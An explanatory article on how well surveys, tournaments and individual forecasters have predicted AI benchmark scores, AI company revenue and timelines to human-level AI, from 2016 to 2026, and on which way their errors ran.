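The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term views to trust. It found almost no correlation between tournament participants' accuracy so far and their estimates of the risks by 2100, so it could not use accuracy to choose among those estimates.

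### A second survey that did worse than the first

AI Impacts asked the researchers in its 2016 and 2022 surveys to predict the dates of 32 milestones as well as human-level AI. In his 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander graded both sets of answers. He found the 2016 medians strikingly good, with six milestones coming earlier than expected and six later. The only result outside the researchers' intervals was that AI had still not beaten the best people at the video game Angry Birds.

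The 2022 researchers had six more years of evidence, but many of their dates were worse.

| Milestone | Median in 2016 | Median in 2022 | When AI reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite right answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write code for simple sorting algorithms | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
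| Prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 |

When Alexander was writing in 2023, nine milestones had come earlier than the 2022 medians and none had come later. That comparison is unfair because the earliest median was 2024, so no milestone could yet have been late. His other figure is stronger evidence against the forecasts. Eight of the nine happened before the date by which the researchers gave them a 10% chance of happening. If the researchers were calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones should ever happen that early. Three of the nine had happened before the survey began, and ChatGPT reached another five within about three months of the survey's end, though the researchers had expected those five to take four to ten years.

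Alexander suggests that people choose a wait that sounds reasonable, such as five years for something fairly hard, whatever the current year. Forecasts made this way looked prescient in 2016 and foolish in 2022. If people always did this, their dates would have moved six years later between the two surveys, whereas the dates would not have moved if people had stuck to them and learned nothing. The median change was three years, halfway between these cases.

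The 2022 survey was more accurate than the 2016 survey in one important case. Its forecast date for proving publishable theorems was 29 years earlier, though still too late. Only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had also answered in 2016, so the change was not a revision by the same people.

Metaculus users forecast AI better than a simple formula based on past frequencies, but their advantage is smaller than on questions overall. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the site, 56 of them about AI. The users' advantage was 0.88 points on the AI questions, compared with 1.25 on all questions. The AI questions may simply have been harder.

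### Forecasts for the end of 2025

The best data on AI forecasters' intervals come from a survey that the AI Digest website ran around the start of 2025. The 421 participants were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. On each question, between 111 and 149 participants added an optional 80% interval to their forecast. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

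| Value at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
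| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

Overall, about 77% of the 906 intervals contained the outcome, which is close to 80%. For the finance executives who forecast the stock market, the figure was 36%. The AI forecasters had an easier task in some ways, because they were forecasting only a year ahead and knew the starting scores. Epoch AI revised the OSWorld score upwards after publishing it, so the coverage figure for that test may be too high.

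All 906 intervals also depend on only seven outcomes, so good calibration on average may be partly luck. The forecasters' intervals were slightly too wide for three of the tests and much too narrow for revenue. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, though a correct one would have reduced the error only partly.

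FrontierMath allows a direct comparison of earlier and later forecasts. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24% on the test, when the previous best was 2%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that this score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 from people who answered before the announcement. Their median proved about 30 percentage points too low, while the median from people who answered afterwards was about 10 points too high. The people who answered later were much more accurate, although they overreacted by roughly a third.

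This case also shows that small revisions aren't always best. Anyone who had forecast 11% before the announcement needed to move by about 30 points at once, and habitually revising in small steps would have made their forecast worse.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted faster progress on the tests than people who expected it later, but the two groups scored about equally well. The second group's slightly better score could easily be due to chance. A good score on this survey is therefore no reason to prefer a forecaster's date for AGI, whether early or late.

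### Forecasts for 2026

Benjamin Todd, who wrote an influential 2025 article on whether AGI would arrive by 2030, later joined the LEAP forecasting panel. In October 2026 he compared his own and others' forecasts with 18 months of results. The "other forecasts" in the table come from several groups.

| Quantity | Todd's forecast | Other forecasts | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% | Mostly lower | 94% by September 2026 |
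| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming contests), end of 2026 | 23% | Lower on average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 6 hours, range about 5–9 | About 3 hours | 3 hours passed in spring 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | – | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | – | Possibly too high |
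| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Range contained the result | 4% | 5.7% |

Todd counted three of his five forecasts as falling within his intervals, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. If these were 80% intervals, a calibrated forecaster would hit three or fewer out of five about a quarter of the time, so the count alone is little evidence about his calibration. The size of the misses is more worrying, because Todd had not expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% until 2030, and they were nearly that high in 2026.

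Todd says his forecasts improved after the end of 2025, once he had corrected two mistakes. He had been unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also treated test scores as if they rose in equal steps, but on the curve they usually follow, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. This is his own judgement of his record, but both mistakes are specific enough for other forecasters to check for.

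Later forecasts were not always more accurate. The AI Digest participants' median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% by the end of 2025. Todd joined LEAP more than half a year after most of them had answered, and he forecast 32% for the end of 2026. Although he had more evidence than they did, his error was much larger.

The LEAP panel's forecasts went out of date unusually fast. In its spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected AI's time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes 18 days after the survey opened, while it was still running. The median forecast implied a doubling time of about seven months. Lifland was using a doubling time of 4.5 months that April, which would have given about five and a half hours by December.

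Even forecasters who had recently done well underestimated how fast AI would progress. Ajeya Cotra placed third of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey and published new forecasts in January 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that by early March, Cotra's forecast for METR's time horizon already looked clearly too low.

Almost everyone underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, according to Todd, the median researcher gave AI a 50% chance of solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, although formally validating the result could take several years.

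The researchers expected a wait of about 30 years, and if the result holds up, the wait was less than two. If the chance of success were the same each year, with the same median, the probability of success by September 2026 would be only about 4%. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had thought AI might master hard problems with known answers long before it could produce new ideas.

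### Which way the errors ran

Most of the scored AI forecasts that have missed since 2021 underestimated the pace of progress. Leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it slightly. Todd found that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. The *AI 2027* scenario was also slightly too fast overall, with events moving at 70–90% of its pace. At 80%, an event it placed two years after publication would happen six months late. But its revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

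However, *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly series that grades public forecasts, found that most of the predictions it collected about 2025 overestimated AI. Its author warns that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to be those who expect impressive results. Tournaments and surveys avoid some of this bias by asking everyone the same questions, so they deserve more weight. But most leave out robotics, and some of the milestones that researchers surveyed in 2016 predicted too early were physical tasks such as folding laundry.

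A forecaster who finds that past errors were all in the same direction should normally correct for it at once. For AI test scores, starting from the recent trend, instead of from halfway between it and an older one, would have helped in most of these cases. But two developments, the scaling-up of language models around 2022 and the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, caused a large share of the misses, so they provide much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated misses would. Two surprises in the same direction are a reason to widen an interval towards earlier dates, but they can't show that the next surprise will also be faster progress than expected.

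The correction is also harder to apply to AGI. A forecaster can expect rapid gains on every test and still put AGI decades away, if they think test scores are a poor guide to most real work. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a researcher who has argued publicly that AGI is several decades away. Erdil's main disagreement with Lifland is about what high scores mean, so accurate forecasts of the scores can't settle it.
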